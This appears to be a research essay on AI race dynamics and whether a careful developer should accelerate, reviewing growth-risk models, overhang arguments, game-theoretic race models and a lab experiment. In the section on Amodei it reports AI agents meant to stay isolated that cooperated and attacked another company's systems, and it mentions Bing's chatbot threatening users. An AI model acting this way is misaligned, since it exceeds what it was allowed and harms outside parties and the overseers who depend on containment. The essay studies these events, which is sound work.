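*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* records a reader's doubt that hurrying through the dangerous period still helps if the risk peaks high enough. In the simple model it does help, and a higher peak makes hurrying more beneficial. But the doubt is justified if the height of the peak depends on when the world reaches it, as it would if safety research progressed in the meantime.

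In the paper's model, faster progress can raise transition risk, lower it or leave it unchanged. The hazard rate varies with the speed of development raised to a power *ζ*, so the total risk incurred at each level varies with speed to the power *ζ* − 1. If *ζ* is 1, speed makes no difference, as in Russian roulette, where the danger depends on how many times you pull the trigger, not how quickly. If *ζ* is 1.5, doubling the speed raises the risk at each level by 41 percent, and if it is 0.5, doubling the speed lowers the risk by 29 percent. I would guess that *ζ* is above 1 for frontier AI, because when new systems arrive close together, the same few evaluators have to examine several at once.

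In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) state the result more cautiously, writing that the growth rate which minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), by the business newsletter 2PM, faster growth raises transition risk if danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, and the safest growth rate may then be finite. 2PM goes further than this passage when it concludes that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely and that risk must be "outrun". A safest growth rate above zero is an argument against stopping permanently, but it doesn't show whether AI is now moving faster or slower than that rate.

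The Kuznets curve also depends on governments buying safety once they can afford it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume optimal policy for this part of the argument and accept that bad policy could overturn it. They add that their paper does not support Andreessen's hostility to heavy regulation, because regulation is one of the main ways growth lowers risk in their model. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a world run by AI systems that do not try to prevent extinction. People there no longer decide how much to spend on safety, so the extinction hazard grows with the economy. The wealth argument therefore fails in the case that most worries people about misaligned AI.

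### Bostrom on when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today. He compares the decision to risky heart surgery. The patient may die during the operation but will certainly die of the disease without it, and waiting for a better surgeon is also dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing.

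He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and would have about 1,400 if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, that is, when *x* is below about 97 percent. That limit depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

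The choice is usually between launching now and launching later. Bostrom cites Binder's (2021) rule that it is best to wait until the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the background hazard rate. Suppose a launch now has an 80 percent chance of going well. On Bostrom's figures, people face a death rate of 2.5 percent a year. Waiting another year then benefits them only if safety work raises the chance of success by about 2 percentage points, which is 2.5 percent of 80.

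Someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction would use the same rule with a different hazard rate. Ordinary deaths do not end humanity, so only the existential risk from other sources counts. If that risk is 0.1 percent a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, waiting is worthwhile if a year of safety work adds more than 0.08 percentage points. The two groups could therefore disagree about whether to hurry even if they agreed on every fact. Bostrom said when he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum that he had planned to analyse the extinction question too, but had left it for later work that might never get done.

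Bostrom's more detailed model is a better guide to how a careful developer might behave. In it, safety researchers make moderate progress before AGI exists, because they can only study weaker systems. Once they have AGI, they can test it and use it as an assistant. Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly rapid progress, after which the easy problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause at that point for some months or a few years. If decision-makers can also choose how quickly to reach AGI, it is often best to speed up first, to reach the productive period sooner, and pause later, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

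This is about the best defence of acceleration a careful firm could hope for, but it only works if the firm can stop once it reaches AGI. None of the leading American developers could pause for months alone without falling behind its rivals. Bostrom himself doubts that anyone can do much to change when AGI arrives, and warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That seems a little unfair to a paper that so often recommends a pause. But Haggstrom is 58, and in Bostrom's model older people should be more willing than the young to take the gamble. His reaction is a reminder that people also care about their children and about whether the world goes on, which the life-expectancy calculation leaves out.

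### The overhang argument

Some people who fear AI have opposed slowing it down because of overhang, unused potential that could produce a sudden jump in capability. If developers stop training larger models while factories keep making chips, whoever resumes will have far more computing power than before. Unused ideas can accumulate in the same way. Gradual progress gives people more warning than a sudden jump.

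Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has made a careful version of this argument. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes him on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He argued that if safety researchers had avoided the method, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

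Replying to the essay in 2023, Christiano suggested that making AI look a year more advanced now might bring overall timelines forward by only half a year. Other things that drive progress, such as chip development, growing investment and the training of new researchers, also take time. If AGI would otherwise arrive in ten years, then on that estimate a one-year jump today would bring it in nine and a half. The world would lose a year of the early period, when AI is weak, but the remaining stages would take half a year longer.

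Suppose faster progress removes one year from the early period and adds half a year to the late one. If a late year is worth twice as much for safety as an early one, the loss and the gain cancel out. If it is worth three times as much, the world gains the equivalent of half an early year, and if the two are worth the same, it loses half a year. If only a quarter of a year comes back later, a late year has to be worth four early ones to offset the loss.

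Christiano expected later years to be worth much more than earlier ones, because governments and companies take a danger more seriously when it is close and researchers can study more relevant systems. Even so, he thought faster progress had probably changed from good to bad around the time of GPT-3, and claimed only that the later slowdown makes up for much of the harm. He also thought he was fairly likely to change his mind, if it turned out that good safety work could not begin until models were advanced enough to study.

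The half-year is a guess. Another participant in the discussion reported that a preliminary look at a small dataset on past technologies had found no sign that a large advance slows later progress. The essay responds that closing an overhang is the same as discovering capabilities faster. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason step by step. A small circle knew the trick for a few years before the large developers began training models to do it, and the essay counts that delay as time gained.

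Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, reject the argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think intelligence probably has thresholds, so steady investment does not guarantee steady effects. An AI that needs a large part of the world's computing power might discover methods that let a thousand better AIs run on the same chips. Training may also take much more computing power than running the finished model, in which case the training chips could run a great many copies once training ends. An overhang can therefore appear even if nobody slows down.

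They also object that some alignment research has to be done in sequence because each step depends on the last. Ten teams can't do ten years of such work in one year, and a rapid succession of stronger models doesn't change that. They also point out that Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly, then set out to build far more computing hardware, which adds to any overhang. This is stronger evidence that Altman was inconsistent than that the argument is wrong.

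Developers could also avoid a jump after a pause by limiting how much computing power goes into capabilities. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that computing power quadruples in a year. A company that normally uses half of its computing power for capabilities research could wait a year and then follow its original path with only an eighth of the larger supply, leaving the rest for safety research and customers. But somebody would have to enforce the limit, since a company free to use all its chips would have a strong incentive to catch up.

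Developers can later make up nearly all of a delay. Lifland estimates that postponing one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. This supports Christiano's point that holding back one part of AI development slows progress much less than it seems to.

But the benefit he described is running out. Acceleration gives time back only if progress would otherwise have been faster later. If companies are now close to automating AI research, a year lost today is lost from the most valuable period, and there may be little time afterwards to recover it.

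### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment risks to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

By September 2026 he wanted AI companies to slow down, for two reasons. One was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He thinks this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

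Amodei's other reason was an incident at OpenAI. La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026) reports that in July, during cybersecurity tests, a large group of AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation began to cooperate and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

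He now believes that time is worth more because researchers can learn from current models how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He calls these models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In his view, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he would use the extra time for, including alignment, research into what happens inside models, longer testing and reducing operational mistakes. His plan for gaining that time begins with outside evaluators and ends with international coordination.

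The claim is plausible for laboratory research. Researchers learn much more from an experiment on deception if the model can deceive. The claim is weaker for laws and institutions, which take years to build however capable the models are. A slower pace from 2023 would have given governments three more years to prepare, and Amodei himself now says that society needs time for public deliberation. Lifland does not accept that a year or two is enough.

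Bostrom, Christiano and Amodei all think time is most valuable when advanced systems exist and are still under control, which makes earlier haste easier to excuse. They disagree about when haste stopped being useful, and Christiano put that point several years earlier than Amodei did. A company that profits from speed will be tempted to put it later still, because until control is lost it can always argue that next year's models will be more informative than this year's. Moving quickly helps only if developers then slow down long enough to use what they have. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day waiting period on its own, whereas the pauses Bostrom describes mostly last months or years.

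## How do rivals react when a careful firm moves ahead?

When a careful firm speeds up, its rivals may give up, copy its methods, hurry, or drop some safety tests to keep pace. If they hurry or test less, the extra danger counts towards *S*, the harm that the careful firm's speed adds, even if that firm did nothing careless. Companies seldom explain why they rushed a product, so most of the research on this question is mathematical.

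### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner finishes its AI, which works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

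A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If enmity is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Firms can have low enmity for selfish reasons. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to firms, points out that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster if coming first brings only a modest advantage, or if a disaster would damage the wider economy.

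Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is what winning is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

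*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the enmity, or complete safety if its lead is larger than the enmity. Leads are measured on a scale where a team with a lead of 1 could take every precaution and still match a rival that took none. When enmity is 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a 70 percent chance of disaster and a lead of 0.6 gives 40 percent. When enmity is 0.5, a lead of 0.3 gives 40 percent and a lead of 0.6 removes the danger entirely.

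Armstrong and colleagues then assign each team's capability at random. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Going from two teams to five narrows the gap between the two most capable teams from a third to a sixth on average, and the winner's average safety falls with it. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 percent.

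Knowing more about the other teams can also make a race more dangerous. If two teams with an enmity of 1 know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster is 50 percent instead of 67. AI companies know a good deal about each other, since outsiders test and rank new models soon after release. In Emery-Xu's model, however, described in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, a race is usually less dangerous when both sides' capabilities are public than when they are private. Rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart in capability, but they cut safety drastically if they learn that they are close.

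### The danger of catching up

The displacement argument is often about a careful firm that starts behind. With an enmity of 1, the model gives these results as the careful firm catches up with a reckless leader and passes it:

| Position of the careful firm | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 behind | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 behind | 0.3 | 70% |
| Level | 0 | 100% |
| 0.3 ahead | 0.3 | 70% |
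| 0.6 ahead | 0.6 | 40% |

When the careful firm speeds up, it first reduces the lead that gave the reckless firm time to take precautions. The danger is greatest when the two are level and falls only once the careful firm moves ahead. To make the world safer than before, the careful firm must end up further ahead than the reckless firm had been. A firm that catches up and then keeps pace does the most harm, which is a problem for Anthropic's original plan of staying close to the frontier without necessarily leading it.

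However, the model describes a race with a single finish, so only the gap at the finish matters. A firm can draw level with its rival and overtake it harmlessly if this happens years before anyone can build dangerous AI. In 2026 the leading American developers were only weeks apart, and their chief executives were warning that dangerous capabilities might be close. If those warnings were right and the model is roughly right about close races, such a small gap was dangerous.

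The model's results are more favorable when the careful firm is already ahead, because a larger lead lets it take more precautions. But the model treats capability as fixed. A real rival can respond to a growing lead by buying more chips or hiring more researchers, and the gap may then stay the same while both firms reach dangerous capabilities sooner. The model does not include when firms reach those capabilities, so it leaves out the harm of having less time for safety research.

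The model also makes a team's care depend on its position rather than its character. Every team fears disaster equally and has the same enmity. The leader takes precautions because its lead allows it to, and if two teams changed places, the new leader would behave exactly as the old one did. The model does not include the premise that some developers are inherently more careful than others.

Letting the firms differ in enmity does not automatically help the displacement argument. The leader can take precautions only up to the point at which the follower would undercut it, and that point depends on the follower's enmity. For example, a ruthless firm might have an enmity of 1 and a milder firm 0.5, with whichever is ahead leading by 0.3. If the milder firm leads, it can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, because the ruthless firm would undercut anything higher. If the ruthless firm leads,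 it can maintain 0.6, because the milder firm is less desperate to win. Putting the milder firm in front therefore makes a disaster more likely in this case.

This result holds only if the ruthless firm would use its lead to improve safety, as it would if it feared disaster as much as everyone else. Advocates of displacement usually have in mind a firm that doesn't believe in the danger, or doesn't care. Such a firm would skip the precautions however far ahead it was, so overtaking it would help. The case for displacement is strongest against developers who dismiss the risk, and much weaker against those who accept it but feel too pressured to act on it.

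Anthropic has made some of its caution depend on its lead over rivals. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that in late February the company narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that might pose a catastrophic risk. It now promises to delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so the promise can lapse if a rival closes the gap.

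### Why firms race for a prize they should not want

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety lowers a team's score. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines why. In its model, each firm divides limited resources, such as staff and computing power, between speed and safety. Speed gives the firm a better chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival. If more firms split the same total resources, a larger share goes into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and, once it arrives, is more likely to end in catastrophe.

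The number of firms also affects whether a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI, after allowing for the risk. Above a critical number, the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

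To illustrate with made-up values, suppose a firm gains 30 if it wins safely and loses 100 in a catastrophe, and AGI carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe whoever builds it. Winning for certain is worth 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 100 = −22, so a firm with no rivals would not build AGI. But if a rival is going to build it regardless, staying out is worth −40, while joining the race with an even chance of winning is worth −40 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 30 = −31, so the firm does better by joining. It would still join if its entry raised the risk of catastrophe to 47 percent, because joining would then be worth about −39.

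A firm has a stronger reason to race if it believes it is the careful one. If the same firm thinks its own AGI would carry a risk of only 20 percent, joining the race is worth −18 instead of −31. When rival firms each believe they would build AGI more safely than the others, they all race harder than they would if they thought they were equally dangerous, though at most one of them can be right.

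*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that because all competitors share the risk of catastrophe, it cancels out of each one's decision about when to deploy, so making the catastrophe worse deters nobody. This claim is too strong for firms that can lower the risk by their own choices, but it helps explain how executives can sincerely warn about a danger and keep working towards it.

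### Does another competitor always make things worse?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives figures for the possible effect of an additional private firm. The paper assumes that with three labs, each puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. With two labs, the share falls to 11 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 53 percent. With four, the share rises to 95 percent, the highest the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe to 81 percent. An extra lab raises the chance of catastrophe even though the paper assumes that, at any given speed, the industry's total risk does not depend on the number of labs.

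*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make a stronger product, but a catastrophe follows if anyone passes a threshold that nobody knows in advance. The risk therefore depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. Any stricter player can loosen its restrictions to match and gain strength without adding risk, so in equilibrium all players have equally loose restrictions. The level they settle on depends only on the player who most wants to win, not on how many players there are.

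The worst case in that model is two competitors. A small gain in strength is more likely to decide a contest between two players than one among ten, so the temptation to loosen restrictions shrinks as more players join. The temptation is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players. This ratio is 0.25 for two players and 0.09 for ten. The result holds only if players value survival much more than winning, which seems a fair assumption when the risk is human extinction but perhaps not for lesser disasters.

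The models differ in what firms compete for. In Polborn's 2025 model, every firm ends up with a product, and stronger products tend to win more. That resembles today's chatbot market, where several companies sell rival chatbots. In the 2026 model, a single firm reaches AGI first, and each additional firm makes the others rush. That is closer to the race that most worries people who expect AI to take over AI research, and the finding that more firms mean more danger is probably the better guide to it.

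In Polborn's model, a careful firm could take most of a reckless firm's customers and leave the risk unchanged, because the reckless firm would still set the level of restrictions for every firm, including the careful one. The risk would fall only if the reckless firm stopped competing altogether. That would be worth a great deal, because the remaining firms could then be as strict as the most reckless of them allowed.

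### Visible caution and visible speed

A firm can also influence its rivals by going more slowly. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one firm can convince the others that it will spend more on safety and less on speed, they slow down too because they have less reason to hurry. UChicago Harris explains that a public project that puts safety before speed would offer a safer path to AGI and also encourage private developers to be more cautious.

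A cautious public project helps when it joins the race because everyone expects it to take its time, whereas a fast private firm makes the race worse. A careful firm that accelerates shares the public project's aims but moves as fast as the private firm. Rivals can see its speed in every release but can't see most of its safety work, so they will probably treat it as one more fast competitor.

In this model, AGI always arrives sooner when firms have more resources. When there are few firms, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because a firm can spend more on safety without slowing down. A rich, careful firm with few rivals might therefore advance quickly without neglecting precautions, though AGI would still arrive sooner for everyone.

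A lab that slows down alone may achieve much less than all labs slowing down together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers a case in which one of three labs cuts the share of computing power it spends on capability research from 50 percent to almost nothing, while the other two cut theirs only to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three had made the same cut as the first. The fall of 18 percentage points is about a quarter of the possible gain, but it would still be an enormous benefit from one company's decision.

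The same model gives a condition for how rivals react to a small change in one lab's speed. Write Π for the prize that goes to the winner and *B* for what each lab keeps, win or lose, if there is no catastrophe. When all *N* labs start level, the others follow a lab that slows down if

Π/*B* > *N*(*N* − 2),

and they speed up if the ratio is smaller. For two labs the right-hand side is 0, so they always follow. For three it is 3, and for four it is 8. The condition works in reverse when a lab moves slightly ahead. If the prize is large compared with what the losers keep, falling behind makes the others try harder. If the losers keep a lot, the prize becomes a longer shot for them and they ease off.

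A careful firm that pulls ahead might discourage its rivals or provoke them, depending on how much they expect to keep if they lose. A company with a profitable search engine or a large base of loyal customers can withstand coming second more easily than one that has borrowed heavily and promised investors that it will lead, so acceleration is riskiest when the reckless rival has nothing to fall back on.

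### An experiment with paid volunteers

These models assume that competitors calculate well and know the rules. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead simulates players who tend to copy whoever is doing better. Unsafe players develop faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. When the final prize is much larger than the earnings along the way and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, everyone is better off if all play safe, as long as the risk of a setback is above 33 percent. But safe play takes over only when the risk is above 78 percent. Between those figures, the players settle into unsafe work, although they would all do better if everyone played safe.

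Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned this into a game for participants recruited online. They matched participants in pairs, and each player represented a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. After five rounds, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

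Unsafe play also earned more in each round. Two safe players got 1 point each, and two unsafe players got 2 each. If only one played unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. But the winner, unlike the loser, could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

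Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's general willingness to take risks to predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Unsafe choices made up 56 percent of the total in both groups. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how people behaved in the first two, and it chose unsafe 64 percent of the time. Raising the maximum risk from 10 to 60 percent therefore reduced unsafe play by only about 8 percentage points.

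The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, and the clearest was that people copied their opponents. In a simple analysis, the odds that a player chose unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. This fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. The effect was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for differences between pairs.

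The evidence on the effect of being ahead or behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of unsafe play, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first move. Among players who had just played unsafe, being ahead did not reduce unsafe play. The researchers found no clear effect of position when they assumed that its effect did not depend on the two players' last moves.

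The researchers did not decide who was ahead in the game. A player could get ahead only by playing unsafe more often than the opponent, so the leaders were mostly people who had already taken more risks. The experiment therefore could not include the kind of firm in the displacement argument, which gains a lead through better research while taking every precaution. The nearest equivalent is a player who chose the faster option, and opponents tended to respond by choosing it too.

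The experiment is weak evidence about how AI companies behave. The participants played for a few pounds, for about ten rounds, against one anonymous stranger. A company has many rivals, along with regulators, a reputation and employees who may resign. The setback in the game hurt only the player who caused it, while the harm that matters most in AI falls on other people. Every participant also had a competitor, so the experiment cannot show whether competition made them act less safely. It does give some reason to think people match an opponent's risks even when nobody has harmed them.

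### What companies did after major releases

The release of ChatGPT is the best-documented example of one AI company hurrying because of another. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023, but in mid-November 2022 it heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. If this account is right, the rumours brought the launch forward by more than three months.

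Anthropic was holding back its first Claude at the time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied "costly signals" in AI, including those that companies send when they develop and release language models. Such a signal is believable because the sender gives something up, as Anthropic did with the chance to launch first. But OpenAI seems to have reacted to Claude's existence, not to Anthropic's restraint, which it may not have known about. A firm that delays without saying so gets none of the calming effect that a credible public commitment might have on rivals.

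Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes article from February 2023 that gives another account of the launch. According to Forbes, OpenAI had shelved the chatbot to work on more specialised products and returned to it after those failed to impress its own staff. Forbes also mentioned the effect of tools like Stable Diffusion on the field. The accounts could both be true, since a company can have several reasons to hurry, but together they make it harder to say how much Anthropic's project mattered.

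OpenAI did not expect to start a race. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reports that some employees doubted ChatGPT would succeed, because a chatbot Meta had released months earlier had flopped. If a developer cannot predict whether its own product will succeed, it is unlikely to be able to predict how rivals will react. This is a problem for any careful firm that plans to advance just enough to have influence without provoking rivals.

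The reaction was fast. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and a day later Microsoft unveiled a version of its Bing search engine built on a newer OpenAI model. Bing's chatbot threatened some early users and told a journalist that it loved him. Within ten days Microsoft had limited the length of conversations. Users found this behaviour so quickly that more testing would probably have caught it, which makes Bing one of the better examples of a company testing too little in order to keep up.

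DeepSeek's R1 shows that a trailing developer can also make the leader hurry. The Chinese company released the model in January 2025, and it nearly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model at a much lower price. A week later OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that the company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January, but Altman had said before R1 came out that o3-mini was a couple of weeks away, so the launch is weak evidence of acceleration. OpenAI's later decision to publish open-weight models, its first since 2019, looks more like a response to DeepSeek, although other companies had been publishing such models for years.

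Leading companies also copy one another's direction. Daily Sabah reports that Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models around late 2024, after OpenAI's early success with them. When Anthropic improved its programming tool, Claude Code, in late 2025, OpenAI put more resources into its own, Codex. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks. OpenAI moved staff from planned products to improving ChatGPT, and released GPT-5.2 the same month.

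These episodes are good evidence that rivals respond to each other's progress within weeks or months, but much weaker evidence that the rivals became less careful. A company that moves researchers from advertising to its main model has sped up, but it may have tested that model just as thoroughly. Outsiders rarely learn how much testing time a company had planned before a competitor appeared.

The closest example of a careful firm moving ahead and visibly holding back is Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, which *The Deferral Trap* dates to 7 April 2026. OpenAI released its comparable model, GPT-5.5, 16 days later. OpenAI must have been working on the model long before Anthropic's announcement, so Anthropic's lead probably did not cause the release. Anthropic's restraint did not prevent it either, though OpenAI added safeguards against misuse.

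## When would competing firms choose to slow down?

In the static race models, each team chooses its level of safety once, but real companies can slow down partway, watch what their rivals do and speed up again. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men and ask why coordination is so difficult.

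*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September paper by the same two economists, examines when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. Their answer depends mainly on how dangerous and how profitable racing is.

### Two firms and a safety line

In the September game, two firms can each change speed at any moment, anywhere from a complete pause to full speed. One unit of capability is what a firm gains in a year at full speed. Safety, which includes alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances by *g* units a year, where *g* is between 0 and 1. The firms cannot change *g*.

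There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the safety line. Once it passes the line, both firms face a hazard rate that stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The danger is a state risk because it continues during a pause until safety catches up.

Each unit of capability a firm gains raises its profit by *α*, and each unit its rival gains lowers that profit by a smaller amount, *β*. If both firms advance by the same amount, both therefore earn more.

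A firm that follows the racing strategy always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm's speed depends on its position relative to its rival and the safety line. If the two firms are level and below the line, they race until they reach it and then move along it at speed *g*. If they start slightly above the line, both pause until it reaches them, and if they start far above it, both race. A firm that is behind always races to catch up, while a firm that is ahead decides whether and when to stop and wait.

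### When pacing pays better than racing

Suppose that the hazard rate is a constant *λ* anywhere above the line, and that both firms start level on the line. A stream of profit that grows at rate *k* and is discounted at rate *r* is worth 1/(*r* − *k*) times its current yearly value. If both firms race, profits grow at *α* − *β*, and the chance of losing everything works like extra discounting. Racing together is then worth

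*R* = 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*).

If both firms pace, profits grow only *g* times as fast, but there is no hazard, so pacing together is worth

*P* = 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, which means

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth from racing. With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.2, profits grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race and 5 percent if both pace, so pacing together is better for both when the hazard rate is at least 0.05 a year. The discount rate doesn't affect which option is better. For example, with a discount rate of 20 percent and a hazard rate of 0.10, pacing is worth 6.7 times current yearly profit and racing is worth 5 times.

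This threshold takes account of the profits the firms would lose in a disaster, but not the harm to everyone else. At a hazard rate of 0.04, both firms would earn more by racing, although they would then have about a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about the harm to others.

### Three levels of danger

Each firm chooses only its own speed, so the comparison alone does not show what firms will do. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by changing only its own strategy.

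The pacing strategy becomes an equilibrium at the same threshold, 0.05. If one firm leaves the safety line, its rival sees this at once and races too, so the first firm gets no lead. It gets only the value of racing together, which above the threshold is less than it already had.

Racing stops being an equilibrium at a higher threshold. Consider a leader on the safety line whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to speed *g*, its own contribution to profit growth falls by (1 − *g*)*α*, or 15 percentage points a year in the example. The rival's progress still takes away as much as before. Slowing down is worth this loss only if the hazard rate is above

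(1 − *g*)*α* = 0.15.

| Hazard rate a year | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Yes | No |
| From 0.05 to 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 0.15 | No | Yes |

Between 0.05 and 0.15, both firms prefer pacing but can still end up racing. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case like this with different numbers. If the leader slows down against a rival that never will, its payoff falls by only 1.5 percent, but that is enough to make it race.

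If the hazard rises with distance from safety, the same thresholds apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable. Faster safety progress lowers both thresholds. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, one falls from 0.05 to 0.02 and the other from 0.15 to 0.06. Speeding up safety work therefore makes restraint easier for every firm, including careless ones.

Greater danger also favours restraint in the September game, whereas players in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* race however bad the catastrophe would be. The results differ because a leader that pauses in the September game lowers the risk, since nobody else is at the frontier.

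### What a leader does

A leader that follows the pacing strategy races until it is a chosen distance ahead of safety, which can be zero, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. If the hazard is constant, the leader either makes way for its rival at once or races forever. If the hazard starts low and grows with distance, the leader may race a little further before making way.

The follower races throughout because going slowly would make waiting less attractive to the leader. The leader is waiting for the two firms to draw level, at which point both hold back.

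A large lead therefore makes a firm less willing to slow down. With the earlier numbers (a discount rate of 20 percent and a hazard rate of 0.10), a leader on the safety line slows down only if its lead is less than about two years of full-speed progress. If its lead is larger, the rival would take so long to catch up that the leader does better by racing forever. If the hazard rate is above 0.15, the leader slows down however large its lead is.

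In the static models, a large lead gives a firm room to take precautions, and a close race is the most dangerous kind. In this game, firms find it easiest to slow down when they are nearly level. The results differ because the static models assume a race with one finish, so a firm that is overtaken has lost, while in this game it can respond the next day. The leading American developers are weeks apart. If they can see and respond to each other's moves, their closeness may be less of an obstacle to slowing down than the static models imply.

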